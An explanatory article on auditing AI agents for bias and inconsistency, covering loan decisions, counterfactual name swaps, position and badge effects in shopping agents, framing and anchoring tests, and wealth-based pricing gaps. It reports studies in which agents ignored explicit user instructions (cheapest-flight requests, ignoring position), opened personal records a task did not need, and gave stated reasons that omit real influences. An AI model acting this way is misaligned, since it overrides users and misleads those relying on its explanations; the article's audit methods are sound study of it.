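# Detecting and reporting biases and inconsistencies in AI agents' decisions

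## What counts as a bias or an inconsistency in an agent's decision

An AI agent is a software system that makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf, often over several steps and with tools such as databases, calculators or web search. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which takes in a case and gives its answer in ordinary language. Companies use agents to screen job applicants, rank purchases, route work and assess loans, and the people affected want to know the reasons for a decision. An explanation system is software that provides those reasons, and it may be the agent itself, questioned afterwards, or a separate program. It must do more than repeat what the agent wrote, because a decision can depend on things that the written reasons leave out, and it can conflict with other decisions by the same agent. These faults are usually called "bias" and "inconsistency",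 and both terms need a definition before anyone can test for them.

### The loan agent and its trace

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage firms have begun to put LLM agents into their workflows. Those agents answer a loan officer's questions about an applicant's bank statements and a standard form that lists income, assets and debts. As a running example, suppose a lender goes further and lets the agent decide. The agent receives an application, calls one tool for the credit score and another for sixty days of bank transactions, calculates how much of the applicant's income goes to debt, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and returns "approve" or "reject".

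Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this agent in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They prompted seven language models from 2025 to act as loan officers and make one yes-or-no decision on each of up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Their results apply to those models and applications, so a lender can't treat them as a measurement of its own system.

A trace is the record of a run. The loan agent's trace contains the application, the tool calls and their outputs, the written reasoning and the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts memory operations and messages between agents as part of the trace. It notes that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, a distinction that matters for any explanation. For example, if the credit tool returns another person's file and the agent rejects the applicant because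 of it, the trace shows what caused the rejection but contains nothing that justifies it.

Older explanation methods mostly score each feature of a single input by how much it contributed to a single output. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *From Features to Actions* that these scores ranked features stably for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in runs of many steps. This limitation explains the interest in systems that analyze the whole trace of a run.

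*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that compares what an agent treats as settled with the evidence in its trace. The program splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked one at a time. For a loan, one might be that the stated income matches the payroll deposits. At each step, an LLM proposes whether the agent is acting as though a requirement is settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it, with a pointer to the exact place. Fixed rules discard proposals whose pointers fail a check, then label mismatches, such as a requirement the agent treats as settled without evidence. A final LLM call turns this report into prose and may use only what the report contains.

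Human annotators independently worked through 32 question-answering traces to produce reference entries. Under a strict scoring rule, the program's reports recovered on average 90% of these entries for one agent design, 84% for a second and 64% for a third. An LLM that filled in the same report in a single pass recovered under 8% for the first design. So a program can reconstruct an agent's actions fairly well, at least in question answering, though results vary a lot between agents. Vineis and colleagues do not claim that the program can determine whether the agent's answer was right. Most questions about bias are counterfactual, such as what the agent would have done with a slightly different applicant, and no program can answer those from one trace.

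### Bias and unfairness

In everyday speech, "bias" is an accusation, but its technical meanings vary by field. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) reviews them. Psychologists mean a systematic departure from ideally rational judgement, ethicists mean a departure from a moral standard, and statisticians mean a systematic deviation that may be harmless or even useful. Waters and Honenberger follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly, for whom a bias violates a standard of symmetry that is relevant in the context. They advise anyone who alleges a bias to name the standard and say whether the violation is bad.

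Arcuschin and colleagues define a bias as a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. This is the most workable definition for an explanation system because it can be applied without knowing the correct decision. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) instead defines bias as a systematic deviation from a true state. In lending, the true state is mostly unknown, since a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The causal definition also lets us measure a bias without judging whether it is fair. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction, using "bias" for a fact about the system and "fairness" for the judgement of that fact.

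Under this definition, a loan agent that approves high earners more often than low earners has an income bias, even though weighing income is part of its job. Income bears on whether the applicant can repay, so hardly anyone would call the difference improper.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars creditors from discriminating on grounds that include religion, race, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). To find out whether such a factor affects decisions, testers write counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one case meant to differ in only that factor. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same income, credit score and other risk details, but with names typical of either Black or White Americans. Using pairs that varied religious affiliation, Arcuschin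 and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A policy that forbids the use of religion forbids this shift too, even though it favours minority applicants.

People disagree about whether it is a bias for a model to respond to writing style. In the same study, Google's Gemma 3 27B, also from 2025, approved formally written applications 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones. In one pair, the applicant earned $197,930, had a credit score of 743 and wanted $73,937 for a vacation; the model rejected the casual version and approved the formal one. A lender could argue that careful writing suggests a careful borrower. A critic could answer that style is more closely related to schooling and first language than to repayment, which makes it a proxy, a feature that carries information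 about another one. Both arguments are reasonable, and more test runs will not settle the disagreement.

US law does not settle the question either. Under disparate impact doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender never uses group membership. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, issued a rule that removed this "effects test" from its credit regulation, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule was due to take effect on July 21, 2026, and plaintiffs including two nonprofit organisations sued over it. The Fair Housing Act and some state laws still recognise disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Under the rule, the same preference for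 formal prose could therefore expose a lender to a claim over a home mortgage but raise no federal issue in an unsecured personal loan.

An explanation system cannot work out what counts as a bias or an inconsistency from the agent's behaviour, so someone has to give it a policy. The policy should list the factors that must not influence a decision, specify whether proxies for them are also ruled out, and state which products, places and dates it covers. It should also include any instruction from the user that narrows it further.

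The part about proxies needs care because a name can serve as a proxy for national origin. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits from people and companies with English and non-English names into bank statements, then asked seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. An underwriter may have a good reason to ask about foreign money, but a name is poor evidence of where money came from. If the policy bars national origin but does not mention names, the explanation system can report this shift but has no basis for classifying it. If there is no policy, the system should report the shift without calling it biased.

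### Inconsistency

An agent's decisions or statements are inconsistent when no single rule or ranking could allow all of them. The clearest case is a loan agent that approves an application on Monday and rejects the identical application on Tuesday under the same instructions. An agent is also inconsistent if it says it gives no weight to tone and then decides based on tone.

A flip is a counterfactual pair on which the agent decides differently, and it does not by itself make the agent inconsistent. An agent that approves the formal version of an application and rejects the casual one may be following a stable rule that favours formal prose. That rule may be bad, but the agent is inconsistent only if it also denies following the rule or breaks it in other cases.

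In an invented example, two agents each decide 1,000 pairs of applications, with a casual and a formal version in each pair. Agent A approves only one version in 40 pairs, always the formal one, and repeats every decision when it receives the same files again. Agent B approves only one version in 160 pairs, the formal one in 80 and the casual one in 80, and its decisions change just as often when it receives the same file twice. The flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, is 4% for A and 16% for B. The net effect, the approval rate for formal versions minus the rate for casual ones, is 4 points for A and zero for B. Agent A is biased but completely consistent. Agent B has no tone bias, but chance can decide the outcome for an applicant near the borderline. An auditor who looks only at the net effect will miss B's inconsistency, and one who looks only at the flip rate will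 mistake it for a tone bias.

Waters and Honenberger would also classify departures from logical consistency as biases, specifically "process biases". Separating the two terms is useful for testing because they require very different evidence. Two records can be enough to prove an inconsistency, but they never prove a bias, because a bias is a pattern and two records are too few to establish one.

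Steady errors and random errors are also easy to confuse. Toles and colleagues built two sets of documents for each mortgage question and answer, and checked whether a model that failed on the first set also failed on the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, an error on the second set was 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. They conclude that most errors come from stable false beliefs and few from chance. They may be right, but the ratio alone is weak evidence. A model that had an even chance of being right on a fifth of the questions, and was always right on the rest, would err only by chance. Its ratio would still be 9, because the same questions would be hard both times. Separating the two explanations requires rerunning the same set of documents many times and checking whether the answer changes.

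### Three claims, and what each one needs

Findings about an agent's decisions tend to take one of these forms, each claiming more than the one before:

1. Editing factor X changes this decision.
2. Factor X shifts decisions of this kind on average.
3. The shift is improper.

The claim about a single decision takes more than one rerun to support, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. If an agent approves a borderline file with probability p, two runs on the identical file disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response per version with this randomness switched on, so the flip in any single pair they print, including the vacation loan, could be due to chance. Running each version several times deals with this problem.

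An edit that changes a factor, such as a patient's gender, also changes the wording, and models react to wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them when the patient's gender was swapped, and on 14.1% when a sentence was merely paraphrased. The paraphrase rate is a baseline, and a targeted edit has to change answers more often than that before anyone attributes the changes to the factor.

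A claim about the average needs many pairs from a described population of cases, a statistical test of whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would produce, and, again, the paraphrase baseline. The result applies only to the model, date and task tested, and it does not show why any individual case was decided as it was. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, between 5% and 20% of pairs typically flipped, so the edit usually left the decision unchanged. An applicant whom Claude Sonnet 4 rejected could not infer from the 3.7-point shift that they were refused the loan because of their religion. Nor does a repeatable flip on one file establish a general tendency, since the next file may flip the opposite way.

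An auditor needs a rule as well as a measurement to call a shift in an agent's decisions improper. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity and doesn't judge whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Arcuschin and colleagues treat each detected factor as a candidate for audit, not a finding of discrimination. The rule also determines which measurement the auditor needs. If it forbids any use of religion, one well-tested decision is enough to show a breach, but if it concerns how whole groups fare, the auditor needs figures for those groups.

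A single unedited decision supports none of these claims. Suppose the agent rejects a Hindu applicant with heavy debts. The trace contains the sentence about religion, the debt figures, some reasoning about the debt and the word "reject". This is equally consistent with an agent that ignored religion, one that would have approved a Christian with the same debts, and one that would have approved the same applicant on a second try. Distinguishing these possibilities requires another run, with either the religion changed or the same input repeated.

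An agent's stated reasons for a decision can omit real influences. They are also just another output from the same model, without a second run to compare against. In one of the religion pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. The ratio was the same in both, and neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Each explanation seems plausible on its own. Stated reasons are still worth collecting as claims to check.

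An auditor should therefore start by using the policy to choose which factors to look for. The next step is to test those factors by editing cases and rerunning the agent, then to rule out noise with repeated runs and paraphrases. The auditor should compare the results with the agent's stated reasons only after these tests, because an explanation is not incomplete if it leaves out a factor that never affected the decision. The report comes last and should claim only what the tests support.

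## Biases to look for in a single judgement

A policy may list dozens of factors that should not influence a decision, so it makes sense for an auditor to start with those that have already shifted other agents' decisions. When an agent reads a case and decides it in one step, the outcome can wrongly depend on who the person is, how the case is laid out, or wording similar to that which misleads people in psychology experiments. An auditor can usually test for the effect of a personal trait by swapping a label, and can test for the effect of position by reordering the options. Wording is harder to test because rewriting a sentence tends to change several things at once.

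### Traits of the person judged

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) is one of the larger recent experiments on gender and ethnicity. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that its own magazine, City Journal, describes as free-market, published it in January. The subject is politically contested, but Rozado released every prompt and decision, so a reader who distrusts the publisher can check the data.

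Rozado gave 20 language models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 kinds of choice between two people. In 12, the person chosen gains something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. In the other 12, the person chosen suffers something, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. Language models had written a document about each person, and a heading above it gave a name and a gender. After the model picked someone, Rozado swapped the two headings, left the documents where they were and asked again. A model that ignored gender would pick the same document both times, so it would choose the woman once and the man once.

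When being chosen was good, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions, so a document was chosen 12.8 percentage points more often under a woman's name than under a man's. When Rozado removed the gender field and left only the names, the models still chose the woman 54.1% of the time. When being chosen was bad, they chose the man in 51.3% of cases, a gap Rozado considers mostly inconsequential. Neither of the two medical choices, one about an organ transplant and one about treatment priority, showed a significant gender gap. Of the twelve unfavourable scenarios, only disputes between partners showed a significant gap, with the models blaming the man more often.

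The effects of ethnicity were smaller still. Most models showed no significant difference between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Across all the favourable decisions combined, white candidates were selected slightly less often, with a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. That difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field and left the names. He found no significant differences in the unfavourable scenarios.

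The models favoured women more when choosing whom to promote than when choosing whom to lay off. If they had favoured women equally in both, they would have picked women for bad outcomes about 43.6% of the time, but they did so 48.7% of the time. A result for promotions is therefore a poor guide to layoffs, even with the same models and the same swap, so an auditor has to test the decision that the agent will make.

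Rozado suggests several possible causes, including the online text that models learn from, the views of the people who write and rate training examples, training data generated by older models, and hidden instructions that developers add to prompts. He tested none of them. A general lean in the training text also would not easily explain the near-parity on layoffs.

Some independent studies found similar results. Karvonen and Marks, who tested models on hiring, found shifts in favour of women, and the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues measured in Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minorities. Yang and colleagues found hardly any gender effect beyond the paraphrase baseline when DeepSeek-R1 answered medical exam questions. That fits Rozado's two medical scenarios, though answering an exam question is a different task from choosing between patients. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection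 and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, 2026) cites older research that suggests a different direction, in which GPT-2 and Llama 2 reinforced stereotypes, for example by linking professions to one gender. The two sets of findings can both be right, because making associations in text is different from choosing between candidates, but they are a good reason to test for shifts in both directions.

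The size of a bias can also depend on the format of the question. Rozado's earlier study of CVs, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that models favoured women when comparing two candidates but treated men and women almost equally when assessing one CV at a time. A slight preference may be more likely to decide the outcome when a model must choose between two similar candidates. The loan agent judges applicants one by one, so the 12.8-point effect may not apply to it.

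An agent shows signs of a trait bias when the same document wins under one name and loses under another, and these changes favor one group more often than the other. Hiding names and gender fields reduces the risk, but Rozado recommends still tracking outcomes by group, because other details in a file can act as proxies.

### Order, position and labels

In the favourable gender scenarios, the models Rozado tested chose whoever came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, a slightly stronger preference than their preference for women. Many but not all of the models showed this order preference, and it was weak or absent where being chosen was bad. Order cannot explain the gender gap, since each gender came first equally often. The order figure is slightly less reliable. Each document kept its place when the headings changed, so a strong document in first place counted twice as evidence of a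 preference for the first position, and only the large number of pairs evens this out.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested position more directly in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

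They then fitted a conditional logit model to the choices. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the contributions of position, badges, price, rating and reviews. The probability of choosing product j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products. Because the positions were random, the position part of the score measures a causal effect. Eight products that were identical in every other respect should each sell 12.5% of the time, but the published coefficients imply very different shares:

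| Model | Best slot | Share | Worst slot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favour products in the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 chooses products in the top-left corner far more often than those anywhere else, while Claude Sonnet 4 chooses them slightly less often than chance. With either of these models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of about 17%.

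When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, their preference for products near the top of the page did not shrink substantially. This weakens the defence that the preference is reasonable because real shops put better matches first. Once a user has told an agent to ignore position, it is an improper factor by the user's own rule. The preference also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so misreading a screenshot can't be the whole cause. The experiments do not identify the cause.

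Badges also shifted choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Whether this is a fault depends on what the badge reflects. A shop may base its endorsement on sales and returns, which would make it fair evidence of quality, or on nothing that matters to the buyer. The badges in the experiment were random, so they carried no information, but the agents had no way to know that.

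The order in which offers arrive can affect an agent's choice as much as their place on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which shopping agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants and contractors, then accept an offer. Every model they tested showed a severe bias towards the first proposal, and they estimated that this gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. Consumer welfare, the value of what customers got minus what they paid, fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. It fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues hypothesise that a longer list leads agents to contact worse matches and then accept their early offers, though most of the models contacted only a few businesses however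 many they saw.

Length is the hardest feature of presentation to isolate, because longer text usually carries more content. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model, although three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The experiment did not separate the effect of length from the effects of emphasis and word choice.

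To detect a position bias, a checker can reorder the options and see whether the agent still picks the same product. Eight rotations of an eight-item list put every product in every slot once. An agent that always buys the top item is choosing by position, while one that buys the same lamp all eight times is choosing by product. To detect first-offer bias, a checker can use timestamps in the trace to help find cases where the agent accepts the first offer and pays more than a later, equally suitable one would have cost.

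### Framing, anchoring and similar effects

Psychologists have catalogued many biases in people's judgement. In framing, people answer differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. In anchoring, people's estimates stay too close to the first number mentioned, even if it is irrelevant. Researchers look for these biases in language models because the models are trained on text that people wrote and may have picked up the biases from it.

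*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models, the most of any study of this kind, ranging from tiny open models to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and filled in each scenario's names and numbers in 25 different ways. They asked every question at five levels of detail and collected about 2.8 million answers, which a program sorted into biased, unbiased and unrelated.

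Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen 2.5. Rates also varied widely between biases for the same model. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to fewer than 1% of the questions on confirmation bias, the habit of siding with what one already believes, but to 47% of those on representativeness, which covers guesses based on stereotypes. In one representativeness question, Gemma 2 9B had to choose whether a casually dressed man or a formally dressed one was more likely to be a photographer, or whether it could be either. It chose the casually dressed man, while also stating that clothing has no definite link with profession.

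These percentages may overstate how biased the models are. One example question asks whether laughter in a room is a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and both "good" and "bad" count as biased. A model picking at random would be counted as biased 67% of the time, so some of the smallest models' apparent bias could be an inability to do the task. In another example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble worth 150 on average, with a one-in-five chance of losing 50. Knipper and colleagues treat the safe option as biased, though a financial adviser might recommend it to a cautious client.

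Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, avoided much of this difficulty by comparing counterfactual pairs. Each pair describes a software engineer's dilemma with two options, such as whether to rebuild an old module. One version is neutral, and the other adds wording that nudges the reader towards the worse option. To check that the nudge left the problem unchanged, the researchers had a language model translate both versions into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They kept a pair only if both programs reached the same answer in the same number of steps. They also required the model that wrote each dilemma to give the same answer to it in at least four runs out of five.

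The researchers tested six models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families on the remaining pairs, about 300 for each of eight biases. The average flip rate ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome affects the judgement of an earlier decision. Some of those flips may have nothing to do with the nudge. In the 16 original hand-written pairs, the nudging version averaged 106 words and the neutral one 93. Comparing the neutral version with a paraphrase of it as long as the nudging version would help to show how many flips the nudge didn't cause.

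It is hard to write two frames that mean the same thing. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024) asked three models from 2024 whether they would support an experimental medicine. In one version it would save 300 of 800 patients, and in the other it would kill 500 of 800. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers in 57% of cases, Gemma 2 in 74% and Llama 3.1 in 85%. The paper counts this as framing, since 300 people survive either way. But a drug that fails to save 500 dying patients is different from one that kills 500 who might have lived, and a sensible doctor could support the first and refuse the second. At least some of the contradictory answers may therefore come from reading the two descriptions correctly.

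A checker looking for framing should have someone confirm that the two versions contain the same facts before comparing the decisions. The sign of anchoring is an estimate that moves towards an irrelevant number. Test results are easier to interpret when the correct answer is known. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues took 937 yes-or-no questions and added a sentence that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, for instance by appealing to popular opinion. They also tried pushing the model after it had answered, to see whether it would change its answer. A checker could test the loan agent in the same way, using applications that the lender's rules clearly decide.

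### What a human label explains

Calling an effect "anchoring" suggests that we know why it happens. For people, a partial explanation is that mental shortcuts save effort and usually work well enough, but that explanation doesn't automatically apply to language models. In availability bias, for example, people overrate the risk of flying after hearing about a crash because the crash comes easily to mind. Saeedi and colleagues point out that a model has no personal memories to search, so researchers can't run one classic version of the availability experiment on it, which asks people to recall episodes from their own lives. If a model's answer changes after it reads about a crash, the pattern resembles the human one, but the crash is part of the model's input.

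Sovrano and colleagues leave open whether the models imitate biased human writing or fall back on shortcuts because they have limited computation to spend on a problem. If limited computation were the main cause, harder problems should produce more flips. That happened for five of the eight biases, most strongly for confirmation bias, where the flip rate rose by 34 percentage points from the simplest dilemmas to the most complex. The rate fell by about 17 points for hindsight bias and for the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and did not clearly change for overconfidence. It is not obvious how difficulty would affect the flip rate if imitation were the cause, so imitation is hard to confirm or rule out. Knipper and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step resisted framing better than others of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on the other biases. A single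 mechanism seems unlikely to explain all of these biases.

For now, "anchoring" describes a pattern in a model's answers but does not explain it. The label is useful for deciding what to test, but it belongs in an explanation only if it lets us predict something new, such as that a larger irrelevant number will produce a larger shift, or that the shift will reappear on another task. Until someone has shown that for the agent in question, an explanation system should report the observation itself. For example, it could report that the loan agent set a credit limit of $8,000, and that in repeated runs it set $11,000 when the file also mentioned the price of a neighbour's car. This gives the applicant more information than the word "anchoring" and claims less about what goes on inside the model.

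### Why a bias found on one task can be absent on another

The studies disagree about which biases are serious, but their figures aren't directly comparable. Anchoring was the weakest of the eight effects that Sovrano and colleagues measured, at 5.9%, while Knipper and colleagues recorded biased answers to between 35% and 39% of their anchoring questions, depending on how detailed the prompt was. Sovrano and colleagues counted decisions that changed when a nudge appeared, whereas Knipper and colleagues counted answers of a certain type, with no neutral version for comparison. The models and tasks also differ, so neither figure refutes the other.

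Even with the same method and models, a bias can appear on one set of dilemmas and nearly disappear on another. Sovrano and colleagues used three language models to write dilemmas about software engineering, all of which passed the same checks. All six models they tested had an anchoring flip rate above 11% on the set written by a DeepSeek model, but close to zero on the other two sets. The flip rate for framing also varied, from 39% on the DeepSeek set to 5% on the set written by GPT-4o mini.

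A weak influence changes only close decisions. Suppose an irrelevant detail triples the odds that a loan agent approves an application. An applicant whose chance of approval was 50% now has a 75% chance, but one who started at 98% moves only to 99.3%. The same agent would therefore appear almost unbiased in a test of easy files and heavily biased in a test of borderline ones. Auditors should sample cases near the agent's own cut-off and report how close to it they were.

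Adding detail to a prompt can reduce one bias and worsen another. When Knipper and colleagues made their prompts more detailed, biased answers fell from 28% to 13% in tests of availability bias. In tests of overattribution, which means blaming someone's character for what circumstances may have caused, they rose from 33% to 48% at the middle level of detail. The researchers suspect that the added details drew attention to the misleading part of the story. The whole set of tests therefore needs repeating after a change to the prompt.

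Even a minor change of model can also reverse a position bias. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. A seller or auditor who relied on the earlier result would have been wrong about the direction of the bias.

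## Biases that arise during an agent's run

A loan agent could pass every name-swap and reordering test on single files and still show a bias once it starts work. Those tests put all the model's information in one prompt, but a working agent gathers more as it runs. It looks up data about people, keeps a memory of its earlier decisions, and may receive messages from other agents or feedback on how its decisions turned out. Any of these can introduce an influence that was absent from the original case. For example, the bank transactions that the loan agent fetches to check a salary might include donations to a mosque, and its memory might record that the last two plumbers defaulted.

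### Personal data and the price of a flight

Personal agents shop and book for one user, and many have access to that user's email and account details to tailor their choices. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether this access leads agents to recommend more expensive options to richer users. They ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each trial, an agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. There were three catalogues, one each for flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and PhD programmes in computer science.

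The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each user had a high or low setting on five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once, so the 16 users with high finances had the same mix of the other four attributes as the 16 with low finances. Rich and poor users made identical requests that did not hint at wealth, such as "Find me a flight". In the main condition, the agent could choose to look up each attribute with a tool.

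The outcome was a gap in price between the two groups:

Δ = E[p(r) | finances high] − E[p(r) | finances low]

Here r is the list of five recommendations, p(r) is their average price, and E is the average over users and requests. If an agent ignores wealth, Δ should be close to zero. For Claude Opus 4.8, Δ was $198 for flights, $284 a month for insurance and $3,467 a year for PhD programmes. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every catalogue where their results were usable. Among the GPT-5 models, the flight gap grew with model size, from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5. It was $92 for the newer GPT-5.5.

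Priyanshu and colleagues also ran agents without access to the user's personal data as a baseline. Access to that data raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for poor ones. In both cases, most of the gap between wealthy and poor users came from more expensive recommendations to the wealthy.

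The tool calls in a trace show which personal records the agent opened. They are worth checking because an agent doesn't need a tax return to find a flight, but they don't show whether the agent acted on what it read. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials and had a flight gap of $13, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138. Search results are more useful evidence if the trace keeps them, because they include any cheaper flights that the agent found and left out. The written recommendation is the least useful part, because agents rarely disclosed trading cost against anything else. When the whole profile was in the prompt, the trace contained no lookup to inspect, yet the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was $249, compared with $177 when it had to use the tool.

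### When the gap helps the user and when it overrides an instruction

A gap can reflect good service. A wealthy traveller who just asks for a flight may well want a direct one in a better cabin, and a traveller short of money may be glad not to be shown it. Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off, and they say richer users might prefer what they got. The $198 gap for Claude Opus 4.8 is an average over four kinds of request: one with no stated preference, one for the cheapest flight, one for the most comfortable, and one for a flight under $200. When a request states no preference, the gap is a fault only if the user or a policy has told the agent not to consider wealth.

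A request for the cheapest flight leaves much less room for doubt. With that request, the gap between wealthy and poor users fell to $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21 for GPT-5, but it was $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. These averages over five flights don't show how far any user's list was above the cheapest fare, or whether it included the cheapest flight. But a much cheaper set of five clearly existed, because the model recommended it to the poor users.

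Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall gap, $198, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the clearest fault because it went against an explicit instruction. Opus mostly did as users asked when they wanted the cheapest flight, so most of its gap presumably comes from requests where a richer user might welcome a more expensive option.

Agents can override poor users' instructions too. When users asked for the most comfortable flight, the listed prices rose for both groups, but poorer users still got cheaper lists, even though they had not mentioned cost.

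Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the cheapest one. With the price limit, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. This is partly because fares start at $91, so an agent that obeys the limit can't produce a gap of more than $109. Priyanshu and colleagues also suspect that an agent may read "cheapest" as "cheapest for someone with this income", whereas $200 means the same for everyone. They did not test that explanation, but a user who wants to pay little has good reason to state a limit.

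These figures come from synthetic users who were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably makes wealth easier to detect than in a real inbox. Each user made a single request, and no prompt told the agent not to profile people. The researchers dropped 5 of the 39 combinations of model and catalogue because Gemini models invented too many options or prices. For each catalogue, they also had only about 200 trials without personal data, so the $14 reduction measured for poorer insurance buyers could be due to chance.

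### Why blocking an attribute may not work

One possible remedy is to hide the sensitive attribute from the agent. Priyanshu and colleagues tried blocking one attribute at a time. In a separate test, they removed the profile and left only an inbox of ten emails. The table shows the flight gap in dollars for five of the models they tested.

| Model | Full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Full inbox only | Two emails only |
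|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 59 | 248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 17 | 197 | 91 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 23 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 41 | 149 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | −2 | 25 | 5 | 13 |

Hiding users' jobs widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models. It also raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. One plausible reason is that half of the wealthy users had low-paid jobs, which suggested they were not wealthy. Without that information, the models may have given more weight to the financial data.

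The design of the experiment almost guaranteed that blocking financial data would seem to solve the problem. The other four attributes were balanced between rich and poor users, so an agent without financial data had no way to tell the groups apart. Among real users, attributes are correlated, so a job or postcode can serve as a proxy for wealth. Suppose the flights an agent recommends to executives cost $150 more than those it recommends to other users, and that 80% of rich users and 20% of poor users are executives. With financial data blocked, the gap between rich and poor users would still be (0.8 − 0.2) × $150 = $90. In the experiment, half of each group had senior jobs, so the same agent would have shown no gap. The near-zero figures show that the agents had been using the financial data, but not that blocking it would work for real users.

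The inbox trials are closer to the real problem. Each user had two emails for each attribute, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. The body of "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. With the full inbox, the flight gap was on average a third as large as with the full profile. When the agents could see only the subject lines, no model had a statistically significant gap, so the information must have come from the email bodies.

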